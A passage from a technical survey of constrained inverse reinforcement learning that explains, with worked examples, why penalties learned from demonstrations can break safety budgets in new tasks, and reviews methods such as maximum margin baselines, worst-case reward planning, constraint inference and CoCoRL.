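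The proof uses the same CMDP with one state and two actions. In one task both actions have a reward of 1, and in the other they have rewards of 0 and 1. The expert randomises evenly in both tasks because no other policy is safe. For this policy to be optimal in an ordinary MDP, the term added to the reward must be the same for both actions in the first task but 1 higher for the first action in the second task, and no single function can meet both conditions.

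The two routes show what goes wrong if we use a fixed penalty anyway. With the true rewards of 1 and 0.6, taking each route half the time is optimal only if L carries a penalty of 0.4. Suppose the pay for L then changes, while F still pays 0.6 and the limit stays in force:

| L pays | Best safe return | Penalty that the budget calls for | L after the old penalty of 0.4 | Agent's choice | Agent's true return |
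|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | any mixture | 0.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | always L | 2, at twice the budget |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | always F | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | always F | 0.6 |

When L becomes more attractive, the old penalty is too small and the agent ignores the limit. When L becomes slightly less attractive, the penalty is too large and the agent gives up permitted trips that would have raised its return from 0.6 to 0.75. The error does no harm only in the last row, where the expert wouldn't want to use L anyway.

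In optimisation theory, this penalty is called the Lagrange multiplier of the budget. Liu and colleagues treat planning under one constraint as ordinary planning with the reward $r - \lambda^* c$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. This multiplier depends on the reward, the transitions and the budget, so a new task generally needs a different multiplier. Lindner and colleagues suspect this is why agents in their driving simulation broke the rules much more often when a learned penalty was combined with a new reward.

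The penalty also doesn't specify the size of the budget. In the two-route example it is 0.4 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, so even if we recovered it exactly, we couldn't tell whether the expert may take L on 10% or 90% of its trips. The proportion of trips on which the expert takes L contains that information, but an agent that simply maximises the penalised reward doesn't use it.

A penalty that keeps adjusting works better than a fixed one. The abstract of *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states that a class of problems that includes CMDPs and apprenticeship learning can't be expressed with a reward that stays fixed over time. The paper treats these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the rewards.

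For the two routes, we could raise the penalty on L by 0.1 after each round in which the agent takes L and lower it by 0.1 after each round in which it takes F. At a penalty of 0.35, L is worth 0.65 and the agent takes it. The penalty rises to 0.45, L is worth 0.55, and the agent takes F. The agent then keeps alternating between the routes, and the even mixture of its two policies is the best safe policy. But we can't set up this game without knowing which trips the constraint restricts and what the limit is, which is what we hoped to learn.

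### Total bans

If L is banned, meaning the budget is zero, the expert doesn't need to randomise and always takes F. A reward that ranks F above L makes this the only optimal policy, so an agent that optimises the recovered reward obeys the ban as long as nothing else changes. Zero is one of the exceptional budgets because always taking F meets it exactly.

However, the expert's behaviour doesn't show how large the penalty for breaking the ban should be. Any penalty of at least 0.4 on L is consistent with the expert when the true rewards are known. If the rewards are unknown and bounded between −1 and 1, a margin method can assign 1 to F and −1 to L, the largest gap the bound permits. Adding these values to a new task in which the reward is 3 for L and 0.6 for F gives totals of 2 for L and 1.6 for F, so the agent breaks the ban. A CMDP with a budget of zero would forbid L whatever its reward.

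We could choose a larger bound, but we would need to know the greatest advantage that L could have in any future task, and that advantage can build up over time. If passing through a forbidden cell once gave access to an extra reward of 1 at every later step, that reward would be worth about 10 in total at $\gamma = 0.9$, well above a one-off penalty of 2.

If the agent can slip into the forbidden cell from a cell it can't avoid, no policy has a cost of zero, so none can satisfy a total ban. The budget must then be positive, and the best safe policy may again have to be random.

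### When the agent keeps the expert's randomness

The propositions imply that some optimal policies are unsafe, but not that the agent must choose one of them. In the two-route example, an agent that chooses routes with the probabilities in Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model would stay within the budget. The two routes have equal recovered rewards, so the agent would take each one half the time.

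Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. They study an agent that maximises its reward minus a regulariser, a function of its behaviour that penalises some policies more than others. If the regulariser is strictly convex, as it is when it favours high entropy, the agent has exactly one optimal occupancy measure. If some policy also stays strictly within every budget, the optimum of the CMDP is the optimum of an ordinary MDP whose reward includes a suitably weighted penalty for each constrained quantity.

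Without a regulariser, the best safe policy is only one of the optimal policies once a penalty in the reward replaces the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's published counterexample resembles the two-route example. Two actions have rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. The penalty for taking the better action is 1, which reduces its reward to 0 and makes every policy optimal, including the unsafe ones.

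The protection comes from the agent's randomness and disappears if the agent maximises the reward without the entropy bonus. Suppose the limit allowed L on 70% of trips instead of half. The expert's 70/30 split then matches the commuter's, and both maximum entropy and maximum margin planning recover a higher reward for L. An agent that maximises either reward always takes L, and there is no longer a tie that might lead it to a safe policy by luck. With a limit of 30%, both methods would favour F, so the agent would be safe but would earn 0.6 instead of 0.72.

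### Binding budgets hide part of the reward

Randomness in the expert's behaviour also helps less with identifying the reward when a budget binds. Without constraints, Cao and colleagues could recover the reward of an entropy-regularised expert up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a binding budget adds another ambiguity, because adding any nonnegative multiple of its cost function to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The budget already stops the expert from incurring more cost, so rewarding that cost has no effect.

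They illustrate this with two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. Without a budget, an entropy-regularised expert with $\tau = 1$ would take the better action 88% of the time, but the budget limits it to 75%. An IRL method that ignores the budget infers from the 75% that the rewards differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. This estimate is 0.90 too low because it attributes the effect of the budget to the reward. A method that knows the budget can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

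If someone lifted the limit, the expert would go up to 88%, while an agent with the inferred difference of 1.10 would stay at 75%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to work for every budget, and for all small changes in the transitions, only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. This also applies to methods that account for the constraints. One way to meet the requirement is to describe the reward with features whose weighted sums can't reproduce either the costs or potential shaping, but we would have to know beforehand that the expert's reward has this form.

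They tested this on a gridworld of 36 cells, where a move had a 10% chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere. Two groups of cells were limited, and the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each group. The learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure. Some knew the constraints and others ignored them, and some could assign rewards to every cell while others could do so only along the edge of the grid. The table gives the loss when an agent plans with the recovered reward, first under the original budgets and then without them:

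| Learner | Cells that can have a reward | Loss with the budgets | Loss without the budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | edge only | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the constraints | all | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the constraints | edge only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | all | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The loss combines reward and entropy per step, and no policy could score more than about 1.9 on this scale. The learner that ignored the constraints and could use every cell did well under the original budgets but had the largest loss once the budgets were removed. It had fitted the expert's avoidance of the limited cells as part of the reward, so its agent kept avoiding them. This result supports the theory about transfer but is not evidence about broken constraints, because the planner enforced the budgets in the first test and the second had none.

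In a further test with recorded trajectories, limiting the sum of the absolute values of the reward weights gave rewards much closer to the true one than limiting the length of the weight vector did. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to sparsity, which suited a true reward with only two nonzero cells.

### Why matching the expert is safe and re-optimising is not

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for the apprentice's return carries over to costs. Suppose a cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c(s) = u^\top\phi(s)$, and the apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. If the expert is safe, then

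$$J(\tilde\pi) = u^\top\mu(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; u^\top\mu_E + \|u\|_2\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \xi + \|u\|_2\,\varepsilon.$$

This is the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, with the cost weights in place of the reward weights. In the 2 by 2 grid with one feature per cell, the cost weight on B is 1 and the others are 0, so an apprentice with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 makes at most 0.50 discounted visits to B. The budget is 0.45. The apprentice doesn't need to know the budget, the cost weights or the true reward. If it keeps the error in each feature below $\varepsilon$, as Syed and colleagues' linear program is designed to do, the same bound holds with the sum of the absolute cost weights in place of their Euclidean length.

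Apprenticeship learning can be nearly safe in a CMDP where optimising the recovered reward is not. Lindner and colleagues' statement that IRL can't guarantee safety is correct for an agent that replans from scratch with the recovered reward, but it doesn't cover an agent that keeps the matching policy. However, matching works only where there is an expert to match, so an agent with a new goal or new transitions has to plan again.

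The features also have to include whatever quantity the budget restricts. If the 2 by 2 grid had a single feature covering both B and C, an agent that always went through B would match the expert's feature expectations exactly but visit B twice as often as permitted.

Even with the right features, the apprentice has to follow the whole mixture of policies. In the two-route example, a designer who instead picked the policy with the highest reward from the algorithm's list would choose "always L".

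Trying to outperform the expert carries a similar risk. In the example for Syed and Schapire's game, the commuter stayed at home one day in five, and the apprentice improved on this by taking each route on 50% of days. If the commuter stayed at home because each road could be used on at most 40% of days, the apprentice breaks both limits. Including the negative of each feature would prevent this but would also rule out any improvement.

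## Maximum margin baselines in constrained gridworlds

The two propositions show that optimising a recovered reward can exceed a budget, but not how often or how seriously. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in small gridworlds. They were mainly testing their own method, CoCoRL, which learns a set of safe policies from demonstrations, and used adapted IRL methods as baselines. Most baselines use maximum entropy. The maximum margin versions appear only in an appendix, on 3 by 3 grids.

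### The grids and the experts

Each 3 by 3 grid has two goal cells and three limited cells in random positions, and two constraints restrict visits to the limited cells. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The researchers drew each expert's reward for each cell from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 1 for goal cells and 0 for the others. The experts in a grid therefore have the same goals but value them slightly differently. They also have the same budgets, which the researchers drew uniformly at random and redrew if no policy could satisfy them.

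According to the appendix, the agent must avoid the limited cells, but a positive budget permits some visits. Since a randomly drawn budget almost never equals the cost of a deterministic policy, the experts usually have to randomise when a budget binds, as in the previous section.

The researchers solved the linear program for CMDPs to find each expert's occupancy measure. To turn it into a policy, they divided the occupancy of each cell-action pair by the total for its cell. In a cell that the expert never enters, both numbers are zero, so the code has to fill in some policy there. This choice affects a margin method, which compares actions in every cell and treats the filled-in policy as the expert's preference.

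The tests used three settings. In the single environment, the agent pursues an evaluation reward in the grid where the experts gave their demonstrations. The new task moves the goals to different cells, and the new environment changes the chance of slipping.

The final version of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* gives a slip chance of 0.2 for the demonstrations and 0 for the new environment, but calls the setting with 0.2 "a deterministic environment". The first version, from May 2023, has the two values swapped, so the word "deterministic" is probably left over from it. That version already used the 3 by 3 grids, so the experts in the margin test probably didn't slip.

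In each setting, Lindner and colleagues tried 26 different numbers of demonstrations, with 100 random seeds for each number. This comes to 7,800 runs per method across all settings, many of which took only a few seconds.

### Normalised return and constraint violation

The normalised return is the agent's return under the evaluation reward divided by the return of the best safe policy. A value above 1 means that the agent exceeded a budget, since no safe policy can score higher than 1. An unsafe agent can also score 1 or less, so the plots also show the constraint violation, which is zero when the agent stays within every budget.

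For example, suppose the agent starts in the top left cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The goal is in the top right cell and has a reward of 1, and the cell between them is limited to 0.45 discounted visits. Going straight to the goal takes two moves, and going around the limited cell takes four.

| Policy | Visits to the limited cell | Return | Normalised return | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 0.90 | 8.10 | 1.10 | no |
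| Wait one step, then straight | 0.81 | 7.29 | 0.99 | no |
| Each route half the time | 0.45 | 7.33 | 1.00 | yes |
| Always around | 0 | 6.56 | 0.90 | yes |

An agent that waits one step before going straight is unsafe even though its normalised return is below 1. Averaging can also hide violations. If the agent always goes straight in one run and always goes around in another, its average normalised return is 1.00, although it exceeded the budget in the first run and gave up permitted reward in the second. The published plots average over 100 runs, so a return near 1 is hard to interpret without also knowing the violation.

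### Three ways to separate the constraint from the goal

A reward recovered from one of these experts reflects both the expert's goal and the limits imposed by the budgets. An agent with a new goal needs only the information about the limits. Lindner and colleagues tried three ways of extracting this information as a vector $c$, with one number per cell, that the agent adds to the evaluation reward.

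Let $\pi_i$ be the policy of expert $i$, and let

$$g_i(s,a;r) = V^{\pi_i}(s) - Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

be the gap between following that policy and taking action $a$ once first, when the reward is $r$. The gap is linear in $r$, so all three methods are linear programs. Each one has an unknown $\zeta_i(s)$ for every expert and cell, which can't exceed any of the gaps in that cell.

**Average.** This method recovers a separate reward from each of the $k$ experts:

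$$\max_{r_i,\,\zeta_i}\ \sum_s \zeta_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \zeta_i(s) \le g_i(s,a;r_i) \ \text{ for every } s, a, \qquad |r_i(s)| \le 1.$$

It then uses the average of the recovered rewards as $c$. Averaging is meant to cancel out the experts' differing goals and leave the effect of the constraints they share.

**Shared reward.** This method fits all the experts at once and gives each one its own reward $r_i$ plus a common term $c$:

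$$\max_{r_i,\,c,\,\zeta_i}\ \sum_{i,s} \zeta_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \zeta_i(s) \le g_i(s,a;r_i + c), \qquad |r_i(s)| \le 1, \quad |c(s)| \le 1.$$

**Known reward.** The third method receives the experts' true rewards, so only $c$ and the $\zeta_i$ are unknown:

$$\max_{c,\,\zeta_i}\ \sum_{i,s} \zeta_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \zeta_i(s) \le g_i(s,a;r_i^{\text{true}} + c), \qquad |c(s)| \le 1.$$

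Averaging depends on the experts' goals cancelling out, which they don't in these gridworlds. The experts in a grid all have the same goal cells, with an average reward of 1, so the average could still attract the agent to the old goals in the new task.

In the earlier two-route example, the expert is allowed to take the higher-reward route L on only half of its trips. Every reward consistent with its behaviour therefore values L and F equally, as does the average of these rewards. If this average is added to the reward for a new task that favours L, the agent takes L every time and uses twice the budget. The recovered reward included the penalty the agent needed, but the higher task reward for L cancelled it.

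### Ng and Russell's inequalities without their margin

Lindner and colleagues assume that the agent collects the reward of the cell it enters, not the one it leaves. In matrix form, the gaps for action $a$ are then $(P_{\pi} - P_a)\,D\,r$, with

$$D = I + \gamma (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} P_\pi.$$

This is the inverse from Ng and Russell's condition in another form. Expanding that inverse as a sum gives

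$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots = I + \gamma\,(I + \gamma P_\pi + \dots)\,P_\pi = D.$$

So the gaps are the same as Ng and Russell's when the expert is deterministic, but the objective has no $\lambda$ term to favour sparse rewards.

A more serious difference is that the printed inequalities apply to every action, including the ones the expert takes. Ng and Russell compare the expert's action only with the alternatives. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the expert's probabilities, so

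$$\sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\, g_i(s,a;r) = 0.$$

If the average gap over the expert's own actions is zero, at least one of these gaps is zero or negative, so $\zeta_i(s)$ can't be positive. This also holds for deterministic experts, because the gap for the action they take is zero. The maximum of the objective in the average and shared-reward programs is therefore zero, and a reward reaches it exactly when all the gaps are nonnegative, meaning the reward is consistent with the expert.

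The program therefore no longer selects for a wide margin. In the corridor where the expert always goes right, it gives the same score to the true reward $(0,0,1)$, the zero reward and $(0, 0.9, 1)$, the reward that kept an agent from ever reaching the goal in the longer corridor. The reward it returns depends on the solver.

The shared-reward program is even less informative. For any vector $c$ with entries between −1 and 1, setting every $r_i$ to $-c$ makes every expert's total reward zero everywhere, so all the gaps are zero and the objective is at its maximum. Every permitted $c$ is therefore optimal, including one that rewards the agent for entering limited cells.

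Ng and Russell avoid this problem by leaving out the expert's action, but a random expert takes several actions. In the two-route example, leaving out L gives the single condition $\zeta \le (r_L - r_F)/2$. The program then sets $r_L = 1$ and $r_F = -1$, and the agent always takes L. Leaving out F gives the opposite result. The recovered reward therefore depends entirely on which action we leave out, and the expert isn't optimal in either case.

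The text of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* describes a different objective, the sum of the gaps to all actions. With the consistency conditions, this objective would still favour some rewards over others, because actions the expert never takes can have positive gaps. It wouldn't help in the two-route example, where the expert takes both actions.

The experiment's code may use that objective or leave out some actions, so we can only infer from the printed program that the solver's arbitrary choice affected the published results.

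### Why knowing the rewards isn't enough

The known-reward program does better because it fixes the true rewards. The zero vector is no longer a solution in the two-route example, since the expert's reward favours L and a penalty has to offset it. But as Proposition 2 implies, different experts can require different penalties, and the program can return only one.

Suppose five experts have the same budget of half their trips. Route F gives each of them a reward of 0.6, and L gives them 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. For an even split to be optimal, the penalty on L must be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. With a penalty $p$, the highest possible $\zeta_i$ for an expert whose required penalty is $p_i$ is $-|p - p_i|/2$. The sum of these values over the five experts is highest when $p$ is the median of the required penalties, 0.4.

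The agent then faces two new tasks. In the first, the reward for L is 1.05, or 0.65 after the penalty, so the agent always takes L. Its normalised return is 1.27 and it uses twice the budget. In the second, the reward for L is 0.95, or 0.55 after the penalty, so the agent always takes F and its normalised return is 0.77. The two returns average 1.02.

More demonstrations improve the estimate of the median but don't fix this, because in about half of new tasks drawn from the same distribution, the reward for L will still be more than the penalty can offset. Over many tasks the agent takes L about half the time, which matches the budget, but in any single task it takes L either always or never.

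The bounds on $c$ cause another error. In the 3 by 3 example above, a penalty of 1 on the limited cell is too small to make the two routes equal, because going straight is still worth $8.1 - 0.9 = 7.2$ and going around is worth only 6.56. The program therefore has to change the rewards of other cells too. One solution lowers the reward of the goal cell by about 0.42. If the goal moves elsewhere, the agent will slightly avoid the old goal cell, even though no constraint applies to it.

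### What happened in the 3 by 3 grids

Lindner and colleagues found that neither the margin methods nor the maximum entropy methods produced safe solutions. The margin methods had slightly better returns and slightly worse safety than the maximum entropy methods. CoCoRL was the reference in both comparisons.

The results are available only as plots, with means and standard errors. The axes give a rough idea of the scale:

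| Setting | Marks on the return axis | Marks on the violation axis |
|---|---|---|
| Single environment | 0.95 to 1 | 0% to 20% |
| New task | 0 to 1 | 0% to 20% |
| New environment | 1 to 1.8 | 0% to 10% |

In the single environment, the returns were probably all close to that of the best safe policy, so the methods differed mainly in safety. Returns seem to have varied much more when the goals moved, as we would expect if the learned term still contained the old goals. The axis for the new environment goes up to 1.8, so some average returns were probably well above 1, which is possible only if agents exceeded their budgets.

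The margin methods' better returns aren't evidence that they learn rewards better. An agent can earn more by exceeding a budget, so a slightly higher return with a slightly higher violation may just mean that the agent gave the constraints less weight. An agent whose recovered term was close to zero would optimise the evaluation reward, earning the highest possible return and exceeding every budget that limited that return. A solver that chose arbitrarily among consistent rewards could push the results in that direction.

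An agent that ignores the constraints would have been a useful baseline. Some of the random budgets are probably so generous that the best unconstrained policy satisfies them, so an agent could be safe in those grids without having learned anything about the constraints. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether an average violation of, say, 10% means that the IRL methods learned most of the constraint or none of it.

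The experiment is good evidence that these particular adaptations are unsafe, but it only weakly supports the general claim that margin methods are less safe than maximum entropy. This is because the reported difference is small and comes from one study of nine-cell grids, and the margin program as printed does not favor a wide margin.

### The 10 by 10 test

The larger test in the main paper uses 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 limited cells and four constraints. Goal and limited cells make up at most 30% of the grid, compared with up to five of the nine cells in the small grid, so the agent has more room to go around a limited cell. The discount factor and the three test settings are the same. Lindner and colleagues ran only the maximum entropy versions of the three IRL methods on the larger grids.

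These versions replace the linear programs with gradient steps like those of Ziebart and colleagues. Each expert's reward has one set of feature weights individual to that expert and another common to all experts. The average method updates only the individual weights, the known-reward method only the common ones, and the shared-reward method both.

One plot for the single environment shows the 95th percentile of each method's constraint value as the number of demonstrations grows. Using this percentile instead of the mean keeps a few good runs from offsetting bad ones. The values range from 0.3 below the limit to 0.5 above it, and the corresponding rewards range from 0.9 to 1.03.

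CoCoRL quickly reaches a safe and nearly optimal solution. The known-reward method earns a high reward but stays unsafe, even though it has the most information. We would expect this from a penalty that fits the typical expert but is too small for many new rewards.

The average and shared-reward methods, two of the three baselines, are unsafe with few demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, both are safe in at least 95% of runs in this setting, but they earn less than the best safe policy. The general statement that the IRL methods fail to return safe solutions is therefore too strong here. The lower rewards suggest that the learned penalty became too large, like the fixed penalty that made the agent give up permitted trips on route L.

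Computing time is probably not why the larger test leaves out the margin methods. With 40 demonstrations, the shared-reward program for a 10 by 10 grid has about 8,100 unknowns and 20,000 inequalities besides the bounds. Zhu and colleagues solved a program with about 2,600 inequalities in under two seconds, and the average method needs only 40 programs of 500 inequalities each. Running the margin methods with the expert's actions handled explicitly and with a $\lambda$ term would test Ng and Russell's actual method on constrained experts.

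## Learning the constraints, or planning for the worst reward

The baselines in the previous section represented the experts' limits as a single vector and added it to the new reward. Agents that optimised the sum exceeded their budgets. Other methods replace that vector with the set of all rewards consistent with the experts' behaviour, a list of forbidden places and actions, or the range of behaviour that mixtures of safe experts can produce.

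### Planning for the worst consistent reward

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, keep every reward that is consistent with the expert and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\mu \in P_F}\ \min_{w \in P_R}\ w^\top \mu.$$

$P_F$ contains the feature expectations of all policies and their mixtures. $P_R$ contains the weight vectors, with entries between −1 and 1, under which the expert's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The two sets can come from different environments if the features are the same, so the agent can plan on a map that the expert never saw.

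This differs from Syed and Schapire's game, which compares the apprentice with the expert. Suppose there are two possible rewards. The expert's route earns 100 under one and 70 under the other, while a second route earns 90 under both. Syed and Schapire's apprentice takes the expert's route because the second route could earn 10 less than the expert. With $\varepsilon = 25$, both rewards are consistent, and the max-min agent takes the second route because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route.

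$P_R$ has one inequality for every policy, too many to list. To test a weight vector, Huang and colleagues compute the optimal policy for it in the expert's environment. If that policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$, the vector is inconsistent and violates that policy's inequality. Their practical algorithm uses this test in a repeated game. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of all the weights so far, and an opponent finds the consistent weights that are worst for the agent's policies so far. Both add random noise to the totals they optimize against. An equal mixture of all the agent's policies approaches the max-min solution, and halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

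The method needs information that rules out constant rewards. If a reward of −1 everywhere is among the consistent ones, every policy has the same worst case, so the criterion ranks them equally. In the experiment below, the agent seems to know the reward for reaching the goal, which would avoid this problem.

### A terrain the expert never crossed

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the expert demonstrated its policy on a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain. The terrains had rewards between −0.5 and 0, the goal had a reward of 10, and $\gamma$ was 0.95. The agent then had to reach a goal on a 50 by 50 grid, where a new terrain covered about 20% of the cells. For comparison, a second agent knew the true rewards of the four familiar terrains and assigned the new one a random reward between −1 and 0.

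Over 100 runs without slipping, the max-min agent never entered the unknown fifth terrain and used the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert. The second agent often crossed the unknown terrain. When moves had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the max-min agent kept further away from the unknown terrain and entered it only occasionally.

The first result follows almost directly from the method. The expert's behaviour provides no information about the fifth terrain, so the worst reward consistent with it always gives that terrain the lowest permitted value. An agent that used the known rewards and assigned −1 to anything unfamiliar would probably have avoided the terrain just as well, without solving a game. Such an agent would have been a more informative comparison than a random guess.

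This caution loses reward when the unfamiliar terrain is harmless. Suppose the agent can stay forever on terrain with a reward of −0.1 per step, for a total of −2, or cross ten unknown cells to a goal worth 10, where the episode ends. If the reward in each unknown cell could be as low as −1, the worst return for crossing is about −2.04, so the agent stays where it is. The experiment couldn't show this failure because Huang and colleagues selected maps on which the goal was worth reaching under every consistent reward.

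Demonstrations from additional experts can make the agent less cautious. In a pole-balancing task with two unfamiliar zones, an agent that learned from one expert avoided both. When it also had a demonstration from a second expert, which showed that one zone was harmless, it moved further into that zone. Another drawback is the algorithm's running time, which was about 55 minutes on a desktop computer for a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features.

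The method protects against a wrong reward but doesn't enforce a budget. In the two-route example, every reward consistent with an optimal expert gives the limited route L and the free route F equal value, so "always L" has the same worst case as the expert's even split, even though "always L" exceeds the budget.

### Inferring bans from the paths not taken

If we know the expert's reward, we can look for constraints that explain why the expert gave up some of it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer total bans on a state, an action or a feature. They assume that the expert chooses paths as in Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model, where a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward $R(\zeta)$. With a set of bans $C$, the probability of $N$ recorded paths is

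$$P(\text{recordings} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^N \frac{e^{R(\zeta_i)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\zeta \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\zeta)},$$

or zero if any recorded path breaks a ban. The rewards are fixed, so bans can affect this probability only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. The best bans are therefore those that remove the paths the expert would have been most likely to take, without removing any path it did take.

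Taken literally, this would ban everything that doesn't appear in the recordings. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one ban at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. They compare the predicted and recorded distributions of paths using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are the same, and stop when the next ban would reduce it by no more than a chosen threshold. This greedy method removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of bans of the same size would remove.

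Suppose an agent can reach its goal through cell X in two moves, through Y in three or through Z in four, and each move gives a reward of −1. All the recorded demonstrations go through Y.

| Route | Probability without bans | With X banned | With X and Z banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| through X | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| through Y | 24.5% | 73.1% | 100% |
| through Z | 9.0% | 26.9% | 0 |

The algorithm bans X first, which lowers the KL divergence by 1.09. Banning Z would lower it by a further 0.31, so with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm bans both. If only X is really forbidden, the second ban is a false positive, which one recorded trip through Z would be enough to prevent. An expert that followed the model would go through Z on 27% of its trips, so the chance that no recorded trip goes through Z is 53% with two recordings but only 4% with ten.

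### False positives and missed bans

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 by 9 grid where the agent could move in eight directions. The agent had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the known reward favoured short paths. From 100 recordings, the algorithm correctly identified bans on a feature, an action and several cells.

They then varied the threshold and the number of recordings, using ten independent sets of recordings for each combination. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of inferred bans that weren't real, rose with lower thresholds and fell with more recordings. With fewer than ten recordings and a very low threshold, the inferred bans fit the recordings closely but many were wrong, so a good fit is no evidence that the bans are correct. A threshold of 0.1 worked well when there were enough recordings.

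The algorithm also missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left. An agent heading for the bottom right corner would almost never make that move, so its absence from the recordings wasn't surprising. But if the inferred bans were applied to a task with a goal in the upper left, an agent could use the forbidden move. Missed bans can therefore make an agent unsafe, whereas false positives reduce its reward. Bans are most likely to be missed for actions that were useless in the old task.

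Needing to know the reward is less of a problem if we can observe the expert before the constraint exists. Scobee and Sastry estimated a reward from recordings of people walking across an empty room, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle. Their algorithm detected the obstacle but also added three false constraints.

Unlike a learned penalty, an inferred ban holds under any new reward. But bans can't represent a positive budget. In the two-route example, the expert uses both routes, so the algorithm can't ban either, and an agent with a new reward that favours L would take L every time. The method also requires recordings with no violations, and its formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

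### A benchmark and a simpler method

Later methods extend this idea to problems with continuous states and actions. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compare four of these methods on simulated robots and highway driving, and add gridworlds where the recovered constraints can be drawn. They explain that such methods usually assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour. Even with a known reward, several sets of constraints can fit, so the methods look for the smallest one.

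The four methods represent the constraint differently:

- a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's paths from the agent's;
- an adversarial method adds a penalty to the reward that becomes infinite for state-action pairs it considers forbidden;
- a maximum entropy method extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous problems;
- a Bayesian method estimates a probability distribution over how permissible each action is.

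The benchmark measures how often an agent breaks a constraint during a run and how much reward it collects before the first violation. An agent could increase the normalised return in the previous section by exceeding its budget, and the second measure avoids this weakness.

These methods usually alternate between estimating the constraint and solving a constrained planning problem. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the constrained planning step is often unnecessary. Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The usual methods solve

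$$\max_c\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\pi\ \big[J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $r$ the known reward, $c$ the unknown cost and $\lambda$ its multiplier. If the permitted cost functions include every positive multiple of each one, $\lambda c$ is itself a permitted cost. We can then drop $\lambda$ and learn the scaled cost directly, which leaves

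$$\max_c\ \min_\pi\ \big[J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c)\big].$$

This is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. The expression in brackets is the expert's lead over a rival policy, so the method looks for the cost that maximises the expert's lead over its strongest rival, as Abbeel and Ng's margin does. Hugessen and colleagues report matching or beating earlier methods on a range of continuous control tasks, including tasks from the 2022 benchmark.

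In Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, a known-reward baseline learned the same kind of penalty and was unsafe, but those experiments used positive budgets and new rewards, for which the required penalty changes. Hugessen and colleagues' equivalence applies to a single reward $r$, and the benchmark's robot tasks forbid certain locations, so one large penalty can be enough. The simpler method may therefore be a good way to learn constraints for the original task, but the theorem doesn't show that its penalty will work for another task.

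### Staying within mixtures of safe experts

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proposes CoCoRL, a method that avoids penalties and does not require the rewards to be known. It uses demonstrations from several experts that pursue different goals under the same budgets. Let $\mu(\pi_i)$ be the feature expectations of expert $i$. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, and CoCoRL lets the agent use any policy whose feature expectations lie in this hull.

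Every such policy is safe. If each cost is a weighted sum of the features with weights $u_j$, and $\mu(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu(\pi_i)$ with nonnegative shares $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, then

$$\begin{aligned} J_j(\pi) &= u_j^\top \mu(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_j^\top \mu(\pi_i) \\ &= \sum_i \alpha_i\, J_j(\pi_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, \xi_j = \xi_j. \end{aligned}$$

The argument doesn't require us to know the costs, the budgets, the number of constraints or the experts' rewards, and the experts don't have to be optimal. To plan for a new reward, CoCoRL describes the faces of the hull by linear inequalities, treats each inequality as a cost with a budget, and solves the resulting CMDP. These inferred costs don't have to resemble the true ones.

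In the two-route example, the hull is a range for the share of trips on L. The table shows the return CoCoRL achieves with different experts when F pays 0.6 and the true limit on L is half of all trips:

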